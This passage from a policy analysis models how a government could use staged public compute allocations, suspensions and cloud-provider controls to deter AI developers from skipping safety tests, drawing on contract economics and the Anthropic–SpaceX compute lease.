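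Delay also allows breaches to accumulate. Suppose the ministry examines each company's record only before every fourth renewal and imposes the same penalty however many breaches it finds. A company that skips its tests once, just after an examination, gains $30 million and risks $63 million. If it skips them in all four years, it gains about $90 million in present value and still risks only $63 million. The penalty would therefore deter a single breach but not repeated ones. The ministry could fix this by examining records more often or, if it had enough compute left to withhold, by increasing the penalty with the number of breaches.

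### Harm that nobody can undo

The condition leaves out harm to the public. The company compares its own gain with its own loss, so it faces the same threat whether the breach would cost other people $1 million or $10 billion. A court can award larger damages for greater harm, but the most a compute programme can make the company lose in the example is $213 million, even if it discovers and punishes every breach.

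One developer's failure to comply hardly matters for minor obligations. If nineteen developers out of twenty file their reports, the ministry has most of the information it wanted and can press the last one for its report. But if nineteen out of twenty refrain from releasing a model that could do $10 billion of damage, the expected harm from the group is still $10 billion. Excluding the twentieth developer from the next allocation doesn't recall the weights, although it may make other developers more cautious in future.

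Some developers will also cause harm without deciding that the risk was worth it. Bolton distinguishes strategic default, in which a firm could pay its debts but prefers not to, from default by a firm that has run out of cash. A company that believes its model is harmless fits neither case, because it expects no incident and therefore no penalty. Future compute can motivate such a company to take a test that might change its mind, if the test comes before release. A state that fears irreversible harm from the release itself needs a way to prevent the release, such as keeping the weights on its own machines or a law that lets it stop publication.

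### Withholding some or all of it

Between full renewal and permanent exclusion, the ministry has other options. It could give the company half of the next allocation, or suspend it for a year or two and then let it return with the same chances as before. The next table shows how much each response would deter a breach in the open-ended example, assuming the ministry is equally likely to impose each one.

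| Response to a breach | Largest gain deterred ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Half of the next allocation | 11 |
| Suspension for one round | 22.5 |
| Suspension for two rounds | 41 |
| Permanent exclusion | 118 |

A one-round suspension deters as much as the threat to a single remaining allocation, because in both cases the company stands to lose V once. A two-round suspension is enough to make the company run its $30 million test. Permanent exclusion would deter nearly three times as much as a two-round suspension if officials were equally likely to impose either, but they may be reluctant to exclude a company permanently. If they were only a third as likely to do so, permanent exclusion would deter slightly less than the two-round suspension.

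The figure for the half allocation holds only if half the compute is worth half as much. For a training run that needs every chip, half an allocation might be nearly worthless, and the cut would hurt almost as much as a full suspension. A company that mainly uses the compute to serve customers could drop its least profitable users and lose much less than half the allocation's value. Before choosing a partial penalty, the ministry would need to know how the developer planned to use the compute.

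When exclusion is permanent, the ministry's mistakes also reduce the value of a place in the programme. If the ministry wrongly expelled 5 per cent of the honest companies that it would otherwise have renewed, c would fall from 0.9 to 0.855 and the value of a place from $263 million to $217 million. Honest companies would have less reason to join, and those already in the programme would lose less if they were expelled.

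Bolton and Scharfstein also note that if investors cut off a firm after poor performance, its rivals have an incentive to make it perform poorly. The best contract therefore softens the threat to cut off funding somewhat, even though this weakens the firm's incentives. If a ministry took away compute after a serious incident, a developer might likewise look for ways to make a rival's model misbehave in public, or flood the ministry with complaints about the rival. The ministry can limit this by penalising a developer's own conduct, such as failing to report an incident, rather than the incident itself.

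If half an allocation would be useless, the ministry could in principle impose the same average penalty by lottery, with an even chance of full renewal or none. DeMarzo and Sannikov note that financial models that divide time into separate periods sometimes need a lottery to decide whether to end a project. They call this "somewhat unnatural" and show that their own model, in which time is continuous, doesn't need it because the decision depends only on past performance. A public body would find a lottery hard to defend to a rejected applicant, and it could achieve much the same effect by varying the length of a suspension.

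Suspension has another advantage over permanent exclusion if the company still has obligations to the ministry, such as reporting incidents with a model it has already released. A permanently excluded developer has no further compute to gain by reporting, whereas one serving a two-round suspension still has the prospect of returning, worth about $173 million in the example at the start of the suspension.

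## How much do AI developers depend on compute a state could withhold?

The hypothetical company stood to lose $50 million because, without the public allocation, it would have to rent 1,200 chips at the market price. That figure holds only if it could rent them the next day. In practice, a developer may have to wait months for the same chips or get them only in small groups, and the delay can do more harm than the rent. Other developers have so much compute that they would barely notice losing a public allocation.

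### What a refusal costs besides the rent

In the earlier example, the company gained $30 million by releasing its model four months early, or $7.5 million a month. At that rate, each month it spends looking for replacement chips costs it $7.5 million. The next table adds that cost to the renewal value and assumes, as in the basic example, that one further allocation is at stake.

| Wait for replacement chips | Renewal value ($ million) | Largest gain from breach deterred ($ million) |
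|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 22.5 |
| Two months | 65 | 29 |
| Four months | 80 | 36 |
| Six months | 95 | 43 |

A wait of just over two months is enough to make the company run its $30 million test. Scarcity matters less when renewal is open-ended. A four-month wait then raises the largest deterred gain only from $118 million to $132 million, because the company waits only once. By the second year, it will have ordered chips in advance.

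Cluster size has a similar effect. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) point out in *Governing Through the Cloud* that training a large model currently requires chips in one place. If the company can find only 250 connected chips, a training run that would take 100 days on the ministry's 1,000 chips takes 400 days. The company pays for the same number of GPU-hours, but finishing ten months later costs it another $75 million.

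Price matters most to developers that are big enough to own their chips. Roytburg estimates that AI companies pay Amazon, Microsoft and Google a margin of more than 30 per cent on compute. If the invented company could avoid that margin, a free public allocation would save it about $41 million instead of $59 million, and the allocation's renewal value would fall from $50 million to $32 million.

### Start-ups and university teams

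A server with eight GPUs provides about 70,000 GPU-hours a year running continuously. The largest award on Britain's Innovator route, 150,000 GPU-hours, therefore equals more than two years of such a server's time, and Sovereign AI's maximum of 1 million equals about 14 years. A small team that has planned a model around an award of that size has no comparable machine of its own to use if the state withholds it.

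However, a developer can depend heavily on an allocation that is too small to deter much. At $5.60 an hour, 1 million GPU-hours cost $5.6 million. With the same discounting and renewal gap as before, the prospect of losing one such award deters breaches worth up to about $2.5 million. That is enough to deter a late report, but far too little to deter an early release from which a start-up expects $30 million. The rental price may understate the loss, though, because a start-up that can't raise $5.6 million loses the whole project, which its founders may value at much more.

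University teams usually have less to gain from a breach, since they are not racing to sell a product. They may also have more places to apply if one programme refuses them, unless the funders share records or control several machines. Oak Ridge's threat to withdraw Department of Energy allocations is therefore stronger than a ban from a single computer.

### National developers without large clusters

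Some governments support a company that is meant to build a national model but has no large cluster of its own. In April 2025, for example, India's government announced that Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru, would receive 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for six months. That is about 18 million GPU-hours, more than seven times the hypothetical ministry's grant. Renting the chips would cost $100 million at $5.60 per GPU-hour, or $36 million at $2.

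A state probably has the most leverage over developers in this position, because they need thousands of connected chips, which are hard to rent at short notice but few enough for a public programme to provide. The main constraint is the state's own capacity. Isambard-AI, Britain's best-known AI machine, has 5,448 chips, so an allocation on Sarvam's scale would take up three-quarters of it. A government with one such computer can have this leverage over only one company at a time, and would have to turn away most of the machine's other users to get it.

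Dependence also varies with who owns the developer. A start-up may have no other way to train its next model, whereas a large technology group can fund the training from its other businesses. Naver, a Korean internet company, declined to reapply after losing its place in South Korea's competition.

### Frontier companies

Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.3 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. That is about $49 million a day, so the ministry's $13 million grant would have covered about six hours of this spending.

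The largest public machines are also small by comparison. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter article that compares the two companies' filings, reports that Anthropic had contracted for about 325,000 GPUs from SpaceX alone by June 2026. JUPITER, the German supercomputer that EuroHPC inaugurated in 2025, has about 24,000. If Britain gave Anthropic all of Isambard-AI for a year, the company would gain about as many GPU-hours as its SpaceX chips provide in six days.

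Anthropic depends much more on its private suppliers. SpaceX accounts for only about 13 per cent of the company's total commitments, but some of those commitments run until 2045, while the SpaceX agreements end in 2029. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Files for IPO at up to $2 Trillion Valuation* lists the four largest cloud agreements. In the table, the annual figure for SpaceX is what Anthropic will pay once it has all the capacity, and the other figures are simple averages over the remaining time.

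| Supplier | Commitment ($ billion) | Runs until | Per year ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Up to 120.5 | 2029 | 37 |
| Google Cloud | 114.5 | July 2033 | 17 |
| Amazon Web Services | 110 | April 2036 | 11 |
| Microsoft Azure | 44.9 | May 2033 | 7 |

On these figures, SpaceX would receive about half of the annual spending. Its actual share is lower, because Anthropic has other suppliers and also leases chips directly, and spending under the longer agreements may be uneven. But it is still well above 13 per cent.

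Anthropic warns investors that its other facilities might not make up for the loss of a large one, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*. It also warns that the big cloud companies sell competing models and could favour those when allocating capacity, NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports. Money is a further constraint. IBTimes UK cites a Reuters report that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade, about 80 per cent of it non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. Any emergency capacity would be an additional expense.

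A large supplier therefore has considerable leverage over a frontier company, while a public computing programme has little. The SpaceX lease is a useful test of how far a supplier could use that leverage, although in that case the owner of a private company set the condition, not a government.

### The SpaceX lease

Musk said SpaceX could reclaim the compute if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity, but this condition was not in the press release and may not be in the contract. In posts on X quoted in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026), he offered compute to AI companies that take "the right steps", but did not define those steps or the harm. Willison assumes that Musk would decide what counted as harm.

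Such a vague condition is a weak deterrent even if a court would enforce it, because a developer that can't tell what its compute supplier would consider a breach has little reason to change its behaviour. In May, the investor Gene Munster told Roytburg that the deal had an 80 per cent chance of lasting two years, and attributed the remaining risk to Musk's habit of changing his mind. That risk gives Anthropic less reason to comply, because it could lose the compute even if it did.

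Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for compute until May 2029, but either side could leave on 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). A week later, Musk described the deal as a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice after that. He said SpaceX had asked for the short term and "might need it back" if compute became very scarce, though he also promised Anthropic a reasonable way out (The Telegraph India). SpaceX's final prospectus ruled out notice during the first three months, which together with the notice period probably make up Musk's 180 days. The reason he gave for wanting a quick exit was SpaceX's own need for chips, not Anthropic's behavior.

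By October, the companies had enlarged the deal and postponed the first date on which either could give notice. Anthropic's registration statement, which Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* quotes, gives the new amounts. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* reports the notice dates from Anthropic's amended statement of 10 November, and these dates match the newsletter's.

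| | June 2026 terms | October 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment at full capacity | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
| Total | About $44–46 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
| First possible notice | About August 2026 | January and March 2027, for the two agreements |
| Earliest end | About November 2026 | April and about the end of May 2027 |

Under the June terms, SpaceX could have threatened to give notice from August onwards. Under the October terms, if SpaceX objected to something Anthropic did in November, it could not use the ordinary exit clause to take back any compute until April. (A separate right to reclaim compute for harm to humanity, if the contract contains one, might work faster.) Even after notice, the 325,000 chips in the June agreement would provide about 700 million GPU-hours in 90 days. On the assumptions used for the ministry's grant, this is about 36 times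 the compute used to train GPT-4.

The longer guarantee protects Anthropic, and so does SpaceX's reliance on the rent. One unnamed customer provided 34.5 per cent of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or about $5 billion. Bloomberg, citing a person familiar with the matter, identified the customer as Anthropic, which has therefore overtaken the US government as SpaceX's largest customer (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*). At full capacity, Anthropic will pay about $9.3 billion a quarter, which would be about half of SpaceX's revenue if its other revenue stayed the same.

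SpaceX has argued that it does not depend on Anthropic. In June it told the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that it could easily redeploy the capacity to other customers because of the shortage of compute, or use it for its own models, according to Cape Fear Advisors. This is plausible, since Willison reports that Google had also bought capacity by then. But SpaceX had a reason to make this claim, because companies must publish contracts on which their business substantially depends, and it was explaining why it had not published its contracts with Anthropic. It also made the claim when Anthropic was paying $1.25 billion a month, and few other customers could take over a lease of $3.1 billion.

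A rough calculation suggests that a sudden end to the lease would hurt Anthropic and SpaceX about equally. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $1.82 for every dollar it spent on compute and infrastructure. If that ratio held for the SpaceX chips, losing them would cost Anthropic about $5.6 billion of revenue a month, or $2.5 billion after subtracting the saved rent. SpaceX would lose $3.1 billion a month in rent but save on electricity and staff. An analyst whom Roytburg cites expected most of the rent under the original deal to be cash profit, because SpaceX had already built the data centre. At the margin he estimated, SpaceX would lose between $1.9 billion and $2.6 billion a month. Neither company's figure is reliable, because Anthropic uses some of its compute for research that earns nothing yet, and the analyst made his estimate before the price was public.

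Each company's losses would last until it found a replacement, and how long that takes depends on the market. A compute shortage strengthens the supplier's position, because the developer has to wait longer for other chips and the supplier finds a new customer sooner. When the two companies made the deal, Anthropic was short of compute but SpaceX had plenty. Anthropic had planned for tenfold annual growth but was growing eightyfold, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*. SpaceX's AI business was reportedly using only 11 per cent of its chips' potential. A threat by SpaceX to reclaim the compute would not have been very convincing, because the chips would have stood idle without Anthropic.

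SpaceX enlarged the lease despite recent cybersecurity incidents, which Anthropic's filing cites as an example of what can go wrong when AI acts autonomously. This is some evidence of how the condition has worked in practice. Musk either did not regard the incidents as harm to humanity or did not think they outweighed the rent.

SpaceX may have more leverage from capacity it has not yet promised to anyone. According to IBTimes UK, Musk said in November that Anthropic would most likely want another 10 gigawatts, nearly six times the 1.7 gigawatts SpaceX had at the end of September. Anthropic has announced no such order, and until the companies sign one, SpaceX can refuse without waiting for a notice period or breaking a contract. But it would be refusing its largest customer, and it will need customers for the 13 or more gigawatts it plans to build by the end of 2027.

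### Withholding compute the state does not own

A government could withhold far more compute than it owns if it could order private suppliers to refuse a developer. Heim and colleagues propose that cloud companies act as intermediaries between regulators and AI developers, much as banks check their customers to prevent money laundering. The companies would keep records, verify what customers do, and enforce rules. They could refuse compute for a large training run until the developer had the necessary approval, slow down a suspicious job, or close the account of a developer that broke the rules.

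Heim and colleagues consider closing an account "highly feasible", since cloud companies already do it. Detecting a breach is harder. A cloud company can probably tell from its own measurements whether a customer is training a large model, and it can estimate how much compute the run uses. It can't tell whether the customer has carried out a particular safety test unless it looks at the customer's code and data, which cloud companies generally promise not to do. Heim and colleagues hope that secure hardware will eventually let a developer prove that it ran a test without revealing anything else. For now, a regulator would have to find out about a skipped test by other means and then tell the cloud companies.

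A refusal by every cloud company would help the ministry by weakening the developer's outside option. Suppose it would cost the hypothetical developer $200 million, four times what the developer loses when only the ministry refuses. With the same renewal gap, the threat would deter breaches worth up to $90 million. But officials may hesitate to carry out a threat that could close a company down. If the chance that they would do so fell from 80 per cent to 20 per cent, the threat would deter only breaches worth up to about $23 million, almost exactly the same as the ministry's own refusal.

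A developer can also avoid the cloud. Anthropic leases some chips directly and has them hosted in dedicated data centres, and other companies own their data centres. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover compute that a company supplies to itself, but such a company can hardly monitor itself independently. They see a similar problem when a cloud company has close financial ties to a developer, as Amazon has to Anthropic, because both profit from the developer's progress and might agree to submit false reports. In these cases, a state would need inspectors and direct powers over the developer.

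In the United States, the government would probably need new legislation. Heim and colleagues based their analysis on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, but the statutes behind it remain relevant:

- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president restrict transactions with foreign persons after declaring a national emergency. It does not give the government the same control over an American developer.
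- The Defense Production Act lets the government demand information from companies. In the authors' view, this falls short of a system for continuing oversight.

Even when the order was in force, they found no explicit power to make a cloud company stop a foreign customer from training a model that might be misused later, and none covering models developed domestically. A rule the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 would have required cloud companies to identify their foreign customers, but it had not taken effect by March 2025, according to AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. Export controls go further in a few cases. Kharon, a sanctions research firm, describes US guidance under which a cloud company may need a licence to serve a developer headquartered in China if the company knows of a link to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

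A law that made compute depend on past conduct would have to define when a developer loses access and who decides. Heim and colleagues also call for formal channels between regulators and cloud companies, and a process for appeals and corrections. If the government ordered SpaceX to stop serving Anthropic in November 2026, the order would conflict with SpaceX's promise not to cancel the lease before 2027, so the law would need to override that promise and protect SpaceX from a claim for damages.

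Few governments could use such a law against a frontier company. All four suppliers in the table above are American, so Washington could in principle reach most of Anthropic's rented compute. A smaller country can regulate the data centres on its territory, but a developer can rent machines elsewhere over the internet. Heim and colleagues expect some customers and cloud companies to move if one country acts alone. They suggest that the United States and its allies could sell advanced chips only to countries that adopt similar rules, but acknowledge that this could damage the American chip industry. Restricting chip sales to whole countries would also be a serious step to take over one developer's missing safety test.

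A government might also use control over compute for purposes unrelated to safety. IBTimes UK reports that the Trump administration designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models. Anthropic sued, alleging retaliation, and a federal judge in California ruled in its favour, but the dispute remains under appeal. If the same officials had held a general power to cut off compute, they could have threatened Anthropic's access to every data centre it rents. A law that allowed the government to withhold compute only for specific, proven breaches would make such threats harder, and developers would know what they had to do to keep their compute.

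## How should an allocation be divided over time?

A ministry that relies on its own compute has to decide before the award how many instalments there will be, how large each will be and when to release it. Suppose it awards the invented company 10 million GPU-hours, enough to run 1,200 chips continuously for 347 days, which would cost $56 million to rent at $5.60 an hour. It could release 60 per cent at the start and 40 per cent after a single gate, or it could release 20, 30 and 50 per cent, with a gate before each of the last two instalments.

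| Gate | Hours already used (million) | Hours still at risk (million) | Cost of renting those hours ($ million) | Largest gain from breach deterred ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40, only gate | 6 | 4 | 22.4 | 11 |
| 20/30/50, first gate | 2 | 8 | 44.8 | 22 |
| 20/30/50, second gate | 5 | 5 | 28 | 14 |

The last column uses a renewal gap of 0.5, as in the basic example, and leaves out discounting and the cost of complying. The three-part split puts more at risk at both gates. It also limits the ministry's losses, because a company that fails the first gate has used 2 million hours of public compute rather than 6 million.

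None of these threats would stop the company from skipping its safety tests for a gain of $30 million. At the first gate of the three-part split, the ministry could deter that breach by widening the renewal gap to about 0.67, perhaps through better inspection. At the second gate, even a punishment that was certain to follow would not deter it, because the remaining hours are worth only $28 million.

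The ministry can choose the instalment sizes by working backwards from the last gate. It takes the largest gain it wants to deter there and divides it by the product of the renewal gap and the hourly price. For a gain of $14 million, the final instalment would be $14 million / (0.5 × $5.60) = 5 million hours. The ministry also holds this instalment at every earlier gate, so making it large strengthens deterrence at all of them. How the ministry divides the rest mainly affects how soon it can stop supplying a company that breaks the rules.

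Extra gates reveal breaches sooner, but they use up machine time. If 1,200 chips stand idle for five weeks while testers examine a model, that gate wastes about 1 million GPU-hours. Ten equal instalments would need nine gates and waste 9 million hours, nearly as much as the grant. The developer would also have only 1 million hours left to lose at the last gate, enough to deter a breach that would gain it up to $2.8 million. Two or three unequal instalments, with the largest at the end, seem better for a grant of this size.

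### Reserved hours lose value as chips age

Some obligations take years to fulfil, so the ministry might want to keep the last 5 million hours in escrow until the company has, say, reported incidents with its model for two years. But newer chips do more work per hour, so customers will pay less for time on old ones. If an hour on the original chips loses 30 per cent of its value each year (an invented rate), the reserve will be worth about half as much after two years.

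| Wait before release | Value of 5 million reserved hours ($ million) | Largest gain from breach deterred ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 14 |
| One year | 19.6 | 9.8 |
| Two years | 13.7 | 6.9 |
| Three years | 9.6 | 4.8 |

To deter a $14 million breach after two years, the ministry would have to reserve 10.2 million hours, more than the whole grant. It would have to reserve even more to account for the company's preference for compute it can use now.

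The ministry can avoid most of this loss by promising a share of its capacity instead of a number of hours. Five million GPU-hours is about 48 per cent of what 1,200 chips provide in a year, so the agreement could reserve 48 per cent of whatever cluster the ministry is running at the time of release. If the ministry has installed 1,200 new chips by then, and they work twice as fast and rent for $5.60 an hour, the company still stands to lose about $28 million.

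A share helps only if the ministry replaces its machines. If it keeps the old chips for two more years, 48 per cent of the cluster is worth $13.7 million, the same as if the agreement had specified hours. The company also takes on the risk that a later government will shrink the cluster. An agreement could address both problems by setting a minimum monetary value and having the ministry cover any shortfall with commercial compute.

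### Reasons to start small and pay late

Economists have studied similar arrangements for officials, foreign investors and start-ups. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, consider police officers and other enforcers who might take bribes. Olken (2017), in *Corruption Lecture*, sets out their model in a few lines. An official earns a wage w, could earn v elsewhere, and can take a bribe b. With probability p the state finds out, and the official then gets only v. Honesty pays if the wage exceeds the outside wage by at least:

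w − v = b(1 − p)/p

For a bribe of $10,000 and a 20 per cent chance of detection, the official needs a premium of $40,000. At a 50 per cent chance, $10,000 is enough. To avoid overpaying its officials, the state can sell them their jobs for the value of the premium. The fee works as a bond, which an honest official earns back through higher pay and a corrupt one forfeits if caught. *Pension Forfeiture and Police Misconduct* (Johnsen and Marcus, 2020) applies a related theory to police pensions, which can serve the same purpose.

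The same logic applies to a reserve of compute, so the ministry can hold less in reserve if it detects breaches more reliably. If better inspection widened the renewal gap from 0.5 to 0.8, the ministry could deter a $14 million breach with 3.1 million hours in reserve instead of 5 million. A start-up that needs public compute probably can't afford to post a cash bond. Escrow avoids this problem because the ministry supplies the bond, though the ministry may have to offer a larger grant than the project alone would justify.

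Research on foreign investment gives a reason to make the instalments grow. *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* (Thomas and Worrall, 1994) models a company investing in a country whose government can seize the output without legal consequences. The company invests less than the efficient amount at first and more over time, in some cases reaching the efficient level. A working paper with the same title (Thomas and Worrall, 1990) explains why steady terms do worse. If the company delays some of its payments to the country, the country has more to lose by seizing the output as the payment date approaches, so the company can safely invest more.

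For a compute programme, the ministry is the investor and the developer is the host that can take the product and leave. The argument favours dividing the allocation 20/30/50 over 60/40. Small early instalments hold back honest developers too, but some companies have accepted a similar drawback. Thomas and Worrall cite evidence that chemical and petrochemical firms built their foreign plants in stages, even where this was worse engineering, so that they would have something new to offer if the host government demanded better terms.

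The same paper warns about withdrawing everything at once. In 1963, the United States cut off aid to Sri Lanka, which had nationalised the fuel distribution businesses of three American oil companies. Sri Lanka then nationalised almost all the remaining ones, since it had no more aid to lose. Cancelling all 8 million remaining hours at the first gate would, like permanent exclusion, leave the company with no more hours to lose. If the ministry cancelled only 2 million, it could still use the other 6 million to press the company to run the missing tests.

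Ray reaches a similar result for a lender and a borrower who can refuse to repay. Unless the borrower already has the best terms it can get, the loans start small and grow, and at first the lender takes almost everything the borrower produces. Later the loans settle at a constant, larger size and the borrower keeps the whole gain. The length of the early phase depends on bargaining power. If the borrower can dictate the terms, the large loans begin immediately. A company is in roughly this position when a government badly wants a national AI model and has no other plausible company to build it. The company may then refuse a small first instalment.

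Start-up investors have another reason for staging, but it applies less well to compute. *Staged Financing* (Neher, 1999) considers an entrepreneur who can't credibly promise not to renegotiate once an investor has put in all the money. If the investor pays in stages, the early rounds create collateral that supports the later ones. *The Dynamics of Venture Capital Contracts* (Bienz and Hirsch, 2005) explains that the entrepreneur's knowledge gradually becomes part of the firm, so the investor's claim gains value even if the entrepreneur leaves. Each instalment of compute tends to weaken the ministry's position instead, because the developer keeps the weights it has trained and depends less on the ministry for the next one. A ministry that also held shares in the company would be closer to Neher's investor, since it would own part of whatever the first instalment produced.

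How venture capitalists monitor firms gives some support to frequent reviews. *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital* (Gompers, 1995) examines a random sample of 794 venture-backed firms. Investors concentrated on early-stage and high-technology companies, where founders know much more about the business than outsiders do. They monitored firms more often in industries with fewer tangible assets, more research spending, and higher market values relative to the accounting value of their assets. An AI start-up that rents its chips and owns little besides its weights fits that description well. However, venture capitalists monitor mainly to decide whether to abandon a weak business, and the study didn't measure whether founders kept their promises.

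### Fitting gates to training runs

An investor can divide $10 million into almost any number of payments, but a training run needs a large group of connected chips for weeks or months. The ministry can therefore assess the company between two runs, or pause a run at a checkpoint and let the company resume if it passes an assessment.

A gate in the middle of a run gives the ministry more leverage, because the company has no finished model yet. But if the ministry stops a run of 5 million GPU-hours halfway and the company can't complete it elsewhere, the ministry has wasted $14 million of compute, and officials may hesitate to cause such a visible loss. A half-trained model is also hard to test for safety, because it may lack abilities the finished one will have. Checkpoint gates are better for simpler questions, such as whether the run matches the plan the ministry approved.

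A gate between runs lets testers examine a finished model if the instalment is large enough to produce one. Suppose the smallest model worth releasing takes 2.4 million GPU-hours, like the one in the original grant. The 2 million hours in the first instalment of the 20/30/50 split would run out before the company finished it. If the ministry then refused to continue, it would have spent $11.2 million on an incomplete model, which the company could finish privately for another $2.2 million.

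The 60/40 split has the opposite problem. Six million hours would be enough for two and a half such models, and a company with two products on the market may value the remaining 4 million hours at much less than their $22.4 million rental price.

The ministry could move 400,000 hours from the second instalment to the first, making the split 24/26/50. The company could then finish its first model, and the ministry would still have 7.6 million hours to withhold at the first gate. This works well if the company already planned to build progressively larger models, since each instalment covers one run. But the ministry can only guess whether the first model will make the company independent. A developer that wants to spend everything on one large model would need a single instalment of 10 million hours, or a gate at a checkpoint during the run.

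Compute for serving users is much easier to divide. The company needs it continuously and gets little lasting benefit from last month's supply, so the ministry can release it monthly. If the ministry refuses a release, the company soon loses customers. Those customers also lose the service, which makes a sudden cut harder to justify if hospitals or public offices depend on the model.

### Who should hold the reserve?

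The ministry can keep the reserve on its own cluster, pay an independent operator such as a university to hold it, or buy credit from a cloud provider. The choice affects how many machines sit idle while the company waits at a gate, a concern that also arose in South Korea's staged competition. The figures below assume that the gate takes five weeks and that the reserve is 5 million hours, worth $28 million.

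| Holder | Cost of waiting | What the developer loses if the ministry refuses |
|---|---|---|
| State cluster | $5.6 million if 1,200 chips stand idle | Connected chips that may be hard to replace |
| Independent operator | Probably less, if it has many users to fill the gap, plus a fee | The same |
| Prepaid cloud credit | About $110,000 in interest, at 4 per cent a year | $28 million of purchasing power |

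Other researchers could run short jobs on a state cluster during the five weeks. If those jobs filled four-fifths of the time, the cost would fall from $5.6 million to about $1.1 million. The ministry would have to be able to stop them on the day the company passed, or an honest company would wait longer than promised. A larger operator can manage this more easily, because 1,200 chips might be only a quarter of its machines.

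Cloud credit moves the problem to the cloud company, which can rent the chips to someone else until the developer needs them. Credit also holds its value better than old GPU-hours, since it buys more computing as prices fall. But it doesn't guarantee that 1,200 connected chips will be available on the right day, and a cloud company would charge extra for that. The developer also has less to fear from losing credit, because it can buy the same service from the same supplier if it can raise the money. If a state cluster refuses it, the developer may have to search for months for a replacement.

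A ministry could save compute by inventing breaches. Olken notes a similar temptation in Becker and Stigler's entry fees, because a state that has collected a large fee gains by dismissing the official without cause. An independent operator might reduce this temptation, but may not solve the problem. Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989), in *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, show why with the example of an employer who must give a worker's forfeited bond to the Red Cross. The employer gains nothing from the payment, but can still threaten to declare the worker in breach unless the worker accepts lower pay or harder conditions.

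A ministry could put the same pressure on a developer even if a university held the reserve. It might threaten to fail the company at the gate unless the company hired in a minister's constituency or dropped a public criticism. To prevent this, someone other than the ministry has to decide whether the company has met its conditions. Dickens and colleagues doubt that this kind of abuse limits the typical employer's use of bonds, and think that damage to morale and legal limits on penalty clauses explain more. But a ministry that is a start-up's only source of compute has more opportunity for abuse than most employers, whose workers can usually find another job.

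### What a gate should check, and by when

Bienz and Hirsch distinguish milestone financing, in which the contract sets what a firm must achieve to get its next payment, from round financing, in which the parties negotiate again before each payment. They examined 464 financing rounds in 290 German firms between 1991 and 2004. The less bargaining power the entrepreneur was likely to have later, the more fully the parties specified the conditions in advance, within the limits of what they could predict.

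A start-up with no other source of compute should probably have fixed conditions, so that the ministry cannot add new demands halfway through the company's programme. The ministry may not know in 2026 which safety tests will matter in 2028, so it could fix the subjects of the tests, the deadlines and the consequences, and let an independent body update the test questions.

Fixed conditions may also lead the company to optimize for the measurement instead of the goal. Bienz and Hirsch cite research on entrepreneurs who manipulate information before a funding decision. A developer could similarly train its model on known test questions, so some of the questions should stay secret until the run is over.

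Olken's field experiment in Indonesia illustrates how much a review can miss. Some villages building roads with public money learned before construction that they were certain to be audited, rather than facing the usual 4 per cent chance. The share of money that went missing fell by about 8 percentage points, but roughly 19 per cent still disappeared. The auditors found at least one fault in 90 per cent of the villages, but most faults were procedural, such as incomplete receipts, and did not prove theft. Officials' relatives also became more likely to get paid work on the projects, and the auditors did not examine this hiring.

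A gate that mostly checks paperwork could go the same way, with many small faults and no proof of the serious ones. The ministry can get stronger evidence from these checks:

- Machine records show whether the company used its hours for the run it had described.
- Independent testers run the agreed safety tests on the finished model, or repeat a sample of the company's own.
- A cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from the weights, shows whether the company later releases the same file that the testers examined. If the company changes the model after the tests, it has to submit it again.
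- Users, other regulators and the company's own logs help the ministry check whether the company has reported incidents with earlier models.

These results have to arrive before the ministry releases more compute and before the company releases the model. On 1,200 chips, the company in the 24/26/50 example finishes its first run on day 84. Under the schedule below, it passes the gate in five weeks.

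| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 60 | The ministry confirms the tests and the results needed to pass |
| 84 | The run ends, and the company submits its records and the fingerprint |
| 91 | Testers have access to the finished model |
| 112 | Testers send their results to the company and the ministry |
| 119 | The independent body decides; the company may release the model and start its next run |

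If the company misses a deadline, the remaining dates move back and it gets no more compute in the meantime. If the testers are late, the company should not be penalized for their delay, so the ministry could advance it one week of machine time, or about 200,000 GPU-hours, for each week of waiting. An advance for all five weeks would keep the company's engineers working and avoid idle machines, but it would reduce the reserve at the gate from 7.6 million GPU-hours to 6.6 million.

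Fast testing also reduces the gain from releasing a model early. With a five-week gate, releasing the model on day 84 would gain the company about $8.6 million instead of $30 million, at the earlier rate of $7.5 million a month. The reserve of 7.6 million hours deters breaches worth up to $21 million, and the 5 million hours left at the second gate deter breaches worth up to $14 million, so the company would wait for the results at both gates. A more capable model may well need more than three weeks of testing, though, and each extra month would add $7.5 million to the gain from releasing it early.

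## When does one large grant end the leverage?

Once the company passes its second gate, the ministry releases the last 5 million GPU-hours and has nothing left to withhold. A ministry that awards all 10 million hours at once also has nothing left to withhold, but it has made no checks along the way.

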